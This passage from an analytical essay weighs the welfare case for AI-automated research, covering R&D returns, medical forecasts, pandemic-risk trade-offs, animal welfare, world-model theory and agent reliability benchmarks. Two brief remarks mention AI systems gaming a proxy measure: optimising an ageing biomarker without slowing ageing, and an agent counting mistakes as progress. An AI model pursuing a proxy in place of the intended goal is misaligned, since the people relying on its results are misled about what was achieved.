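| Research takes 20 years to pay off | $4.90 |
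| The cost includes the new equipment and buildings that embody the ideas | $4.00 to $5.30 |
| Growth is 0.65 points higher, because official figures miss improvements in products | $18.10 |
| Longer lives count as extra income | $15.80 to $31.90 |
| The calculation covers all OECD countries, a group of mostly rich economies | $31.80 |

Jones and Summers consider a return of about $5 per dollar spent on research a conservative estimate and say it is difficult to find an average below $4, but their own numbers are consistent with a lower one. If half of productivity growth came at no cost from workers finding better ways to do their jobs, the $4 in the table would fall to $2. Attributing half of growth to schooling and other temporary causes, as Clancy does, would also reduce it to $2, which is still more than the research cost.

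These are averages over all research, while automated researchers would add to the research that people already do. Extra research returns less if it duplicates other work or if ideas get harder to find. In the notation of the idea production function, Jones and Summers multiply the average return by

λ / [1 + (λ + β − 1) · *g*/*r*].

With MacAskill and Moorhouse's values, a λ of ¾ and a β of 2.4, the multiplier is 0.42, so an extra dollar returns about $5.60. This estimate applies to a small increase in research, not to the last dollar spent after research effort had grown several hundredfold.

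National income also leaves out the risk of future disasters. If a country discovers how to build a terrible weapon and nobody uses it, its income does not fall, even though its people are in more danger.

### Amodei's predictions for health

Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He limits the speed-up to roughly tenfold because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time. Laboratories can run many experiments at once, but each project still needs several rounds. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year.

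He then asks what doctors could achieve by 2100 without AI, and predicts that AI would bring those achievements sooner. This makes his predictions easy to check against past trends.

Amodei predicts that deaths from cancer and new cases will both fall by 95% or more. His main evidence is that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, which he says puts the world on track to eliminate most cancer this century. At 2% a year, death rates would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and a 95% fall would take nearly 150 years. Part of the past decline came from people giving up smoking, which AI cannot speed up by doing more biology. His prediction therefore depends on better treatments than the trend implies, such as drugs that destroy tumours at their earliest stage.

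He expects medicine to "finish the job" of the 20th century against infectious disease, with vaccines based on mRNA, genetic instructions that manufacturers can quickly rewrite for a new target. Scientists must first know what the target should be, and for HIV they have searched for 40 years without finding one that gives reliable protection. AI might find it, but the success of covid vaccines is not evidence that it will.

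Amodei's prediction for inherited disease depends on less new science. Doctors already screen embryos for many single-gene disorders, and in 2023 regulators approved the first treatment that uses CRISPR, for sickle cell disease. He expects better screening to prevent most genetic disease, and a safer successor to CRISPR to cure most people who already have a genetic disease. Embryo screening only helps families who want it and have access to it.

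Amodei's predictions about Alzheimer's disease and mental illness are more speculative, because he is estimating how hard these problems are before anyone knows their causes. He thinks researchers have failed to explain Alzheimer's because they lack tools that isolate one biological effect from many others, and that prevention may be simple once they have those tools. He also expects cures for most depression, schizophrenia and addiction, through a combination of new drugs, finer measurement of brain cells, ideas borrowed from artificial neural networks, and AI coaching. He worked in neuroscience, but he says he is not an expert in psychiatric disease.

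#### A lifespan of 150

The boldest prediction is that human lifespan will double to about 150 years. Amodei argues that this is "on trend", because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the 20th century. That depends on how one extends the trend. World life expectancy has been rising by about 0.34 years per year, and another century at that pace would bring it to about 107.

The earlier gain also came mostly from preventing deaths in childhood, as Amodei acknowledges. A 65-year-old American could expect about 12 more years of life in 1900 and about 18 in 2000. Almost all children in rich countries now survive, so a second doubling would have to come from slowing ageing. Clancy extends forecasts from the US Social Security Administration, in which medical progress slows, until everyone lives to 120. This takes several centuries in his model.

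Amodei gives two other reasons to think that human lifespan could double. Some drugs extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%, and some turtles live for 200 years. The rat results suggest that drugs can affect ageing, but neither example shows that a drug would double a human life. Testing such a drug directly would take decades, so Amodei thinks the most important need may be a reliable biological marker of ageing. If a drug could improve the marker without slowing ageing, searching for the best marker reading would be another case of specification gaming.

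### Hurricane forecasts

A smaller benefit is already measurable. The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025. In that year's Atlantic season, Google DeepMind's model predicted storm paths more accurately than the leading conventional models, which simulate the physics of the atmosphere.

With more accurate forecasts, officials can start evacuating hospitals earlier, and fewer people leave home unnecessarily. How many lives this saves also depends on whether people trust the warning and have transport and somewhere to go. The model is a tool that people built, and people decide what to do with its forecasts. It shows that AI can produce useful knowledge, but not how a population of automated researchers would affect welfare.

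### When science also brings danger

In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Matt Clancy on whether science is good*, Clancy explains how faster science, which he had once thought obviously good, could bring dangers sooner as well as benefits. Suppose better funding makes science 10% faster, so that after ten years it is a year ahead. Suppose also that a cheap method of genetic engineering, which terrorists can use to start a pandemic, arrives in year nine instead of year ten. The world then gets an extra year of benefits from science but also spends an extra year exposed to that danger.

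His report tries to measure both sides. The simplest version has a parent who cares about a child and a future grandchild. The dangerous period starts when the child is born, and from then on everyone has an extra chance *d* each year of dying from an engineered virus. Pausing science for a year would delay the danger by a year. If the child dies, the grandchild never exists, so the extra year of danger costs 2*d* lifetimes. But science would also improve the grandchild's life, by a fraction *x* through higher income and *y* through better health. Science is worth continuing if

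2*d* < *x* + *y*.

A year of science raises later incomes by 0.25%. Clancy measures welfare by the logarithm of income, on a scale where a healthy year today is worth 2, so *x* is 0.0025 / 2, or about 0.125%. A year of science also adds about 0.19 years to a life of 72.8 years, so *y* is about 0.26%. The two sides balance when *d* is about 0.19% a year.

Clancy's fuller model covers the whole world and assumes a discovery takes 74 years to benefit the average person. If health gains gradually shrink, the break-even value of *d* is about 0.13%. This is roughly equivalent to losing the same share of the world's population every year as died because of covid-19 in 2021.

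To estimate the actual danger, Clancy used forecasts from a tournament on catastrophic risks that included up to 89 *superforecasters* (people with good records of predicting short-term events) and 14 biosecurity experts. The two groups debated the questions but still disagreed widely.

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra yearly risk of death from engineered pandemics | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
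| Value of a dollar spent on science | 68 | 48 |
| Yearly risk of human extinction from such pandemics | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 4,375 |
| Value of the long-run future above which pausing science is better | 19,000 years | 95 years |

The second row compares a dollar spent on science with a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. With no extra danger, the value would be 69. Even under the experts' forecast, ordinary pandemics remove less than a third of the benefit.

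Extinction changes the result because it would also destroy the welfare of everyone who might have lived later. Clancy measures that loss in years of the whole world's present welfare. On the experts' figures, a year of science is worth about eight days of world welfare, which is also the expected loss from an extra 1-in-4,375 chance of losing a future worth 95 years. Anyone who accepts the experts' forecast and expects civilisation to last for centuries should therefore prefer to pause. On the superforecasters' figures, the future would have to be worth about 19,000 years to justify a pause.

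Clancy trusts the superforecasters more. In the tournament, the people who best predicted others' answers tended to give lower estimates of risk themselves. Those most worried about AI also gave much higher probabilities for unrelated disasters, such as asteroid impacts, which suggests they are pessimistic in general. In an older study, experts' middle estimates implied 2.75 biological attacks between 2013 and 2022, and apparently only one happened. This last piece of evidence is weak, because a single attack would not be surprising even if the true average were 2.75. None of these arguments shows that the superforecasters are right about a kind of disaster that has never happened.

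He puts the chance that the experts are right at 25%. If they are, he thinks there is a 50% chance that the dangerous discoveries have already been made, in which case a pause would not help, and also a 50% chance that faster science would produce defences soon enough to reduce the risk. That leaves about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk.

Clancy does not weigh that 6% by the size of the loss, because he distrusts models that go so far beyond experience. But if the future were worth more than about 2,000 years of present welfare, a 6% chance of the experts' extinction risk would outweigh the benefits of a year of science. This calculation leaves out the equally likely case in which faster science brings safety sooner, which could cancel the loss. Whether faster science would do more good than harm therefore depends on whether defences would arrive in time,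 and Clancy's figure for that is a guess.

Clancy's model is also a poor guide to automated research. It covers only biological dangers, and it assumes that past trends in income and health continue until some major change, such as AI that causes explosive growth, ends them. It puts the chance of such a change at 2% each year. Clancy's results support speeding up ordinary science a little, but a tenfold acceleration would end the trends on which the model depends.

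### Speeding up only the safe research

If some discoveries are dangerous, governments could try to speed up only the others. The mathematician John von Neumann doubted in 1955 that this would work, because useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, agrees that both come from the same understanding of nature. He worries that science will eventually find "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. Such a discovery may be hard to foresee, since hardly anybody suspected a few decades before Hiroshima that nuclear weapons were possible, though they are neither cheap nor simple.

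Nielsen thinks such recipes are likely to exist and that superintelligent AI would probably speed up their discovery. He admits that this is partly an intuition and people trained in other fields often don't share it. He also points out that the danger of a technology depends on what else exists. A virus is less dangerous to a population that is already immune, so the order in which discoveries arrive can matter more than their overall speed.

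Some evidence suggests that defences would follow new threats. After covid-19 appeared, about 5% of new scientific papers dealt with it, although hardly anyone had studied such diseases before. But scientists also turned quickly to AIDS, and effective treatment still took many years. The mRNA vaccines for covid-19 came quickly because they relied on decades of earlier work. AI could shorten such delays. But an attacker might need only one working virus, while defenders would have to manufacture and distribute what AI designed.

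### Why harms may arrive before benefits

Charles Jones similarly argues that weak links across the whole economy slow the benefits of AI but do not slow harm in the same way, because breaking one link can be enough to cause harm. His example is a criminal who uses an AI system with superhuman programming skills to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

In Benjamin Jones's formula, disrupting one task can change the total far more than improving it. If ten equally important tasks combine as a harmonic mean (θ = −1), making one task ten times as productive raises the total by about 10%, while cutting its productivity to a tenth lowers the total by 47%. A period in which AI is very good at a few tasks could therefore bring serious risks before it brings large gains, although attackers would not always win, because defenders can keep backups and use AI to repair damage.

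People also need time to decide how to use new technology. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the discoveries and events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The United States would drop an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if the government had been forced to decide within 24 hours, it would probably have taken a far riskier course.

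Even if innovation became ten times as fast, people would not think ten times as fast and legislatures would not meet ten times as often, so history would not simply take the same course in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. The law also requires some delays. In 2020, American rules required at least 15 days' public notice before experts met to discuss the Pfizer vaccine, and the meeting took place nearly a month after the company announced its trial results.

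The comparison is a thought experiment, and it probably exaggerates the problem in some fields. The need to build factories and run trials would slow new technology too, giving institutions more time. AI advisers could also help governments understand their options faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that governments should prepare for rapid progress before it starts, for example by making it harder for one group to use advanced AI to seize power. They do not claim that rapid progress would be worse than normal progress.

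### Who gets the benefits

World life expectancy in 2019 was about what Britain's had been in 1975. From comparisons like this, Clancy estimates that the average person in the world is about 48 years behind the leading countries in health and 60 years in income. New technologies now reach poor countries sooner than they used to, but may take longer to become widely used after they arrive.

HIV treatment shows how deadly a delay between developing a treatment and delivering it can be. From 1996, combinations of drugs made HIV a manageable illness in rich countries, at more than $10,000 per patient per year. In 2001, the Indian company Cipla offered a similar combination for about $350 a year. But at the end of 2003, only about 2% of the people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed treatment were getting it. Patients still lacked money, clinics and a reliable supply of drugs.

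Amodei argues that medicine, once it works, has a better record of reaching people than most technologies. He also says that poverty and inequality will affect whether infectious diseases disappear everywhere or only in some places. He predicts a century of medical progress in a decade, but this is a prediction about what medicine could do, and the progress might change little in that decade for someone without a nearby clinic.

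The welfare gain from growth also depends on how income is distributed. On Clancy's logarithmic scale, an extra $2,000 a year does about 18 times as much good for someone who earns $2,000 as for someone who earns $50,000. His model leaves this out by giving everyone alive in the same year the same income. It would overstate the welfare gain if the profits from automated research went mainly to the owners of computers and patents, and could understate it if AI made medicines and teaching very cheap in poor countries.

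### Animals

Soares claimed that science and technology have changed the welfare of animals as well as people, but none of the calculations above includes animal welfare. National income counts chickens as products, and Clancy's model counts only human lives.

Farmers and fishing companies kill enormous numbers of animals. Slaughterhouses alone kill more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens, and at any time there are roughly three live chickens for every person. Research made this scale possible. The discovery of vitamin D let farmers keep chickens indoors all year, and antibiotics helped them keep the birds close together. Breeding made chickens grow faster. In an experiment published in *Poultry Science* in 2014, Zuidhof and colleagues raised chickens of types from 1957 and 2005 on the same feed. At eight weeks, the older type weighed about 0.9 kilograms and the newer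 one about 4.2.

Breeding chickens to grow faster is a success in economic statistics, because the same feed and labour produce more meat, and poor families can afford more protein. It has mostly been bad for the birds, because fast-growing chickens are more likely to have painful leg problems and heart failure, and most live in crowded sheds. If their suffering matters even a modest amount compared with a person's, industrial farming could cancel much of the human gain from innovation, or even outweigh it. Growth economics cannot settle how much their suffering matters, since that is both a moral question and a scientific one about what chickens feel.

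Faster innovation could improve or worsen the welfare of farmed animals. Hatcheries in several countries now use machines that identify a chick's sex inside the egg, so they no longer have to hatch and then kill male chicks of egg-laying breeds. AI could help researchers grow meat from cells at a price that competes with chicken. But it could also help breeders produce birds that grow even faster, or let one worker manage many more sheds. As long as companies fund research mainly to lower the cost of meat, they would have little reason to use automated researchers to develop methods that are better for animals, unless laws or customers required it.

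## Modelling the world and planning long projects

The last premise of the argument is that machines will reliably pursue the goals people intended. This includes reliable execution, because a machine with the right objective is of little use if it cannot finish the work. Research particularly requires the ability to predict the result of an experiment that nobody has run and to choose a sequence of experiments.

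Choosing a good experiment depends on predicting its possible results. Suppose every cell in a batch of batteries fails, and engineers can think of eight equally likely causes. Checking the causes one at a time would take about 4.4 tests on average. A better first test would give one result under four of the causes and a different result under the other four. Each later test could halve the remaining causes in the same way, so three tests would always be enough. To design these tests, the engineers have to predict what result each cause would produce in an experiment they have not yet run.

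### The world-model theorem

Many successful AI systems have no explicit world model, but Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned one, whether or not its designers intended it to. This challenges the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model, so a machine could behave intelligently by reacting to its surroundings without representing them internally.

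The theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states. The agent sees the whole state, has at least two possible actions, and can eventually get from any state to any other. As before, *P* is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, and it does not change over time. A goal is a series of sub-goals, or a choice between two or more such series, and its depth *n* is the number of sub-goals in the longest series. The agent's failure rate *δ* limits how far it can fall short of the best possible agent. If *δ* is 0.1, the agent's chance of achieving any goal of depth *n* or less is at least 90% of the best agent's chance.

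Richens and colleagues showed that an observer who knows only how such an agent acts under different goals can work out an estimate of *P* whose error is at most

√[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. Imagine an agent that has to follow a recipe for a crystal 100 times and can choose to aim for either at most *k* pure samples or more than *k*. Its first action commits it to one of the two. If the recipe works about 30% of the time, a competent agent will choose "at most" when *k* is 90 and "more than" when *k* is 5. An observer who doesn't know the success rate can estimate it by varying *k* and finding where the agent's choice switches, which in this case happens at about 30. Doing the same for every state and action gives a complete world model, even if the agent has no separate component that stores one.

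For an outcome with a true probability of 30%, an agent that is perfect at goals of depth 101 gives an estimate within 6.5 percentage points. If the agent is only a tenth as successful as the best possible agent, the maximum error rises to about 20 points, but it falls back to 6.5 at a depth of 1,001. An agent therefore needs an accurate world model to have even modest success at very long goals.

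The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If an outcome has a probability of 0.1% and the depth is 101, the error can be more than four times that probability. An agent could meet the theorem's standard of competence without knowing that such an outcome is possible, even though rare outcomes sometimes lead to discoveries.

Richens and colleagues proved that an agent pursuing only immediate results can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about how likely its actions are to work, because it only has to know which action is best. A machine that picks each sample for its immediate score might therefore not need a world model, but one that plans a series of experiments would.

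Richens and colleagues also tested their method on agents in a small artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the conditions of the theorem. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state, as in real laboratories, or that act partly at random. It also extends the result to agents that are competent at fewer goals.

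The theorem does not show that any existing system is competent enough to need a world model, or how to build such a system. It also does not show that an agent uses its world model to plan, only that its choices contain the information in that model. The model may also explain little. If two quantities always change together, an agent can achieve every goal in its environment without knowing which one causes the other. Richens and colleagues point out that the agent needs to know this when the environment itself changes. Scientists often need this causal knowledge too, because they want to predict what will happen under conditions that nobody has tried.

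### Orbits without gravity

In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Both accounts predict where Mars will be next month, but only Newton's also explains the tides and the path of a spacecraft.

Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network that learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's laws. The network predicted the paths of planets very accurately. The researchers then gave it a small amount of new information and examined how it extrapolated. If it had learned Newtonian mechanics, the forces it predicted should have obeyed Newton's law. They did not, and the formula the researchers found to describe them made no physical sense.

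The failure has practical consequences. Vafa and colleagues found that models that did better on this kind of test also did better when trained further on new tasks that depended on the same laws.

The orbit experiment does not contradict the theorem, because the network only predicted positions and did not pursue goals. Richens and colleagues would also count a complete table of which positions follow which as a world model, even if it contained nothing about gravity. A model can therefore be good enough for planning in a familiar environment and still lack the explanation a scientist wants.

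Lack of data probably did not cause the failure, because the researchers used up to 20 billion tokens (units of data) to train a network about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) instead examines the network's inductive biases, which lead it to prefer some patterns over others that fit the data equally well. If these biases are the cause, a differently designed network might find the force law in the same data. Current language models can state Newton's law because their training text describes it, but that does not help with undiscovered laws.

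### Forecasting

Forecasting is a useful test of a world model because no system can have memorised answers that do not exist yet. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs contests between people and AI systems on questions about real events.

AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, the first time an AI had won the contest. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* describes a separate comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. In spring 2025 their lead had been 20 points.

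These results show that AI systems can now predict public events about as well as skilled people. They are weaker evidence of how well AI systems can do research. A forecaster can often do well by checking how frequently similar events have happened and adjusting for the latest news, which is closer to Kepler's method than to Newton's. Forecasters also don't have to decide what to do next, as researchers do. Predicting the scores of machine-learning experiments, as models did in *TasteVal*, is closer to a researcher's work, but even the best models fell well short of the best possible prediction.

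### Learning from practice

Researchers also have to improve their world models as a project goes on. Epoch AI tests a similar ability with EBR-bench, in which an AI system plays Earthborne Rangers, a board game obscure enough that the system is unlikely to have memorised it in training. The player explores a wilderness and can achieve up to 21 objectives. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours. In the benchmark's current version, the system plays ten times and only the better of the last two scores counts, so it can use the first eight playthroughs to experiment. It can keep notes, which it needs because the software periodically compresses its record of earlier play.

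Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported almost no sign of learning by AI systems, even over 30 playthroughs. The systems were poor at tactics. "Fatigue" ends the game day early, and they took on 2.1 points of it per round, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. They also explored too little. The game has 32 basic types of card deck, and the strongest deck can achieve perhaps twice as many objectives as the weakest, yet every system used a single type in at least half its practice games. Giving the systems a guide to good strategy added only 2 to 3.5 objectives.

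Newer systems have overtaken that result. According to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card. The best human player had used the same card, so the discovery was legitimate. But the card let players avoid most of what Epoch AI wanted to measure, so Epoch AI banned it.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* page also gives a more direct measure of learning, which is the score after ten playthroughs minus the score when the system gets only two and has to do its best immediately. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other leading systems had gained two or three. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou describes Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially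 over ten playthroughs.

The comparison with people is only approximate. Thirteen people completed the experiment, and Epoch AI measured their improvement from their first two games, which they knew would not count. They may have had less reason to score well in those games, which would exaggerate their improvement. The test may also understate what AI systems can learn. In an outside audit, Generality Labs found in July that the systems filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. Generality Labs recommended making the systems reorganise their notes regularly, but Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it is testing.

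The game is also easier to learn from than most research. Each playthrough takes hours, the rules never change, and a player can start over. A biologist who chooses the wrong experiment may have to wait months for the result and cannot recover the money spent on it.

### How errors compound

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. Over 1,000 steps, its chance is about 1 in 23,000. It would need to get each step right 99.93% of the time to have an even chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error.

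These figures assume that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. Calculating them also requires dividing a project into steps, which is hard to do consistently. METR instead measures a task's length by the time a human expert takes to complete it.

In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an AI agent's 50% *time horizon* is the length of task that it would complete half the time. METR uses more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. To find out how long the tasks take, it pays skilled professionals to do most of them. The agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve that shows how the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which that rate is 50%.

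A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent with this horizon cannot necessarily do any two hours of an expert's work, because METR's human testers resemble new employees who don't know the project, and its tasks have clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check. Agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result.

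#### Ord's half-life

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed a simple model of these results. If a task is a series of steps and each step could end the attempt, the agent might have a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its success rate would then fall like the radioactivity of a decaying substance, with the 50% horizon *h* as its half-life. The chance of completing a task of length *t* is

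*S*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t*/*h*),

and the longest task that the agent completes with probability *q* is

*t* = *h* · ln *q* / ln 0.5.

A 16-hour horizon at 50% success therefore implies a horizon of about 5 hours at 80% and 14 minutes at 99%. The 99% horizon would take about three and a half years to reach 16 hours if horizons doubled every seven months, as they had when Ord wrote, and about two years if they doubled every four months.

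#### Beyond 16 hours

METR's tasks have become too easy to measure the best models accurately. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

METR has relied more on other evidence since then. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before. On a more open-ended research task, however, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

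METR (2026) reached a similar conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2, which it examined in September. It found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

### Whether the failure rate is constant

Ord's constant failure rate no longer looks like the best description of METR's data. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the model in February 2026 after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

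*S*(*t*) = 0.5^((*t*/*h*)^*k*).

If *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant and the formula is the same as before. If *k* is below 1, the failure rate falls as tasks get longer. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every AI model and mostly close to 0.6. His estimate for people was 0.37.

The table applies the formula to a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The last column is for comparison and assumes that people have the same 50% horizon.

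| | Constant failure rate (*k* = 1) | Typical AI agent (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task with 80% success | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours | 45 minutes |
| Longest task with 99% success | 14 minutes | 50 seconds | Less than a second |
| Success rate on a 64-hour task | 6% | 20% | 31% |

A lower *k* means more success on very long tasks and less on short ones. The 99% success figures are not realistic, since nobody can sensibly time a task that takes less than a second. METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. He concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain", although much useful work requires that level of reliability. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

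#### Hard tasks or long tasks

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that a curve like Hamilton's cannot show how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task, because it compares tasks that differ in difficulty.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the other half. Its failure rate is constant within each task, but its overall success rate falls from 75% on one-hour tasks to 47% on eight-hour tasks and then only to 45% on 16-hour tasks. The failure rate seems to decline because the agent fails nearly all of the harder half once tasks last several hours, so making tasks longer adds few failures.

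METR's results show that tasks do differ in this way. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded on all six attempts at about a third, failed on all six at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had had an even chance of success, all six would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

Repeated attempts at the same tasks can help to separate differences between tasks from changes in the risk of failure during a task. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría, who found that the horizon for succeeding once was about 2.3 times as long as the horizon for succeeding four times in a row. In Zhao's model this ratio is 4^(1/*k*), where *k* now describes the risk within a task. A constant risk (*k* = 1) would give a ratio of 4, so a ratio of 2.3 implies a *k* of about 1.6. This would mean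 that agents become more likely to fail as a task goes on.

That conclusion also assumes that the first hour of a long task is as easy as a whole task that lasts an hour. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic. Each step multiplies the previous answer by one given number and adds another, so a 48-step chain can begin with the same steps as a 24-step chain. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the chain ended there, but in only 573 when the chain continued to step 48.

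The same thing happened in three more experiments. With gpt-oss-20b, a model from another family, doubling the chain from 48 to 96 steps lowered accuracy on the first 48 steps by about 32 percentage points. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt seem to have caused much of the decline in both models.

The experiments used small models and an artificial task, so larger models may be less affected. But they show why testing individual steps could overstate how well an agent will do on a whole project. If an agent gets 99% of steps right in isolation but only 98% in a 100-step project, its chance of finishing without an error is 13%, not 37%.

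### ResearchGym

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) describes a more realistic test of long projects. The researchers took five well-regarded machine-learning papers from 2025 and removed each paper's new method from its code, leaving the data, the tests and the older methods. An agent then had up to 24 hours to invent and test a better method. The subjects ranged from reinforcement learning to splitting materials-science text into units that a language model can process.

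An agent that used GPT-5 had three runs on each paper and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. It improved on the older methods in only one of its 15 runs, but in that run its method also beat the one the human researchers had published. Agents that used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had a similar gap between their best and typical results.

Garikaparthi and colleagues identified several reasons for the failures:

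- The agents were impatient and managed their time and computing poorly.
- They were too confident in weak hypotheses.
- They struggled to coordinate experiments that ran at the same time.
- Some projects exceeded the amount of text that the model could consider at once.

More time did not solve these problems, because performance stopped improving after about nine hours.

Some of the faults are in single steps, but most are in the plan. An agent that sticks with a weak hypothesis can run every experiment correctly and still waste the project. The newer agents in the shadow evaluations also stuck with failing approaches, so this weakness is not limited to the older models that Garikaparthi and colleagues tested.

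The one successful run could still be useful. If every run had an independent 1-in-15 chance of success, ten runs would produce at least one success about half the time, and the automatic score would show which run had succeeded. But the only success was on one of the five papers, and fifteen runs are too few to tell whether further runs on the other four would have kept failing.

### Reliability and average accuracy

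An average success rate does not distinguish an agent that fails unpredictably from one that fails only on certain tasks. Suppose a laboratory has ten kinds of task. An agent that always succeeds on seven kinds and always fails on the other three has the same average success rate as an agent that succeeds 70% of the time on every kind.

Rabanser and colleagues' measure of consistency gives the first agent a score of 1 and the second a score of 0.16. If each agent attempts a randomly chosen task five times, the first has a 70% chance of succeeding every time and the second has a 17% chance. The laboratory could safely give the first agent the seven tasks it can do, as long as someone knew which they were. The second agent would be more useful where a failed attempt has minor consequences and is easy to recognise, because it would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts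 at any task.

Predictability, another of the four components, matters most in long projects. An agent that can predict when it is likely to fail can ask for help. Suppose an agent makes errors on 1% of steps, and the steps it flags as doubtful include 80% of its errors. If a person corrects those errors, the chance that 100 steps end up without a mistake rises from 37% to 82%, even though the agent itself is no more accurate.

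AI researchers already study some of these properties, such as how much an agent's results change when a request is reworded or an identical run is repeated. Rabanser and colleagues say this research tends to treat each property as a separate problem. They recommend measuring reliability separately from ability, because more capable agents are not necessarily more reliable. Fields such as aviation also set a maximum acceptable probability for each kind of catastrophic failure. A benchmark that reports only average accuracy cannot show whether an agent meets such a limit.

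### Noticing and repairing errors

As in the earlier ten-step example, an agent can avoid much of the compounding by catching its own errors. Suppose it makes an error on a fraction ε of its steps and corrects a fraction *c* of those errors before they do any harm. The number of steps that it can complete with an even chance of success is then about

*n* = 0.69 / (ε(1 − *c*)).

With an error rate of 1%, the agent can complete 69 steps if it corrects none of its errors, 690 if it corrects 90% of them, and 6,900 if it corrects 99%. Better checking could therefore let an agent take on projects a hundred times as long, even if it makes mistakes just as often.

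Some evidence suggests that agents do repair errors. METR describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem, and an agent could hardly complete such a task without correcting itself. In MirrorCode, a test from Epoch AI and METR, agents work alone, sometimes for weeks, to rebuild existing programs, some with tens of thousands of lines. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the best model had scored 56% by July. An agent that wrote 99.9% of lines correctly and never corrected the rest would produce a faultless 5,000-line program less than 1% of the time. Not every error affects the score, but a result of 56% would be hard to explain if agents could not find and fix many of their mistakes.

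EBR-bench provides evidence that models are getting better at correcting their mistakes. Epoch AI has observed that more capable models keep better notes and learn more from practice. A good note can stop an agent from repeating a mistake even after the software has compressed the record of what happened.

Repair could explain Hamilton's curves, since an agent that corrects its errors could become less likely to fail as it goes on. But Zhao shows that differences between tasks can produce the same curves without any repair. Zhao's arithmetic experiments are mild evidence that repair is not easy. The models could check their work by reasoning before they answered, but they still made more errors on the same steps when the chain was longer.

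How well repair works probably depends on the kind of error. Agents in the earlier experiments were better at repairing crashes than at working out why a method failed. In ResearchGym, the agents could check an automatic score at any time but were still too confident in weak hypotheses. Mythos 5's poor choice of success measures is even harder to correct, because an agent that judges its progress by the wrong measure may count a mistake as an improvement and have no reason to undo it.

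## Making research systems pursue the intended goal

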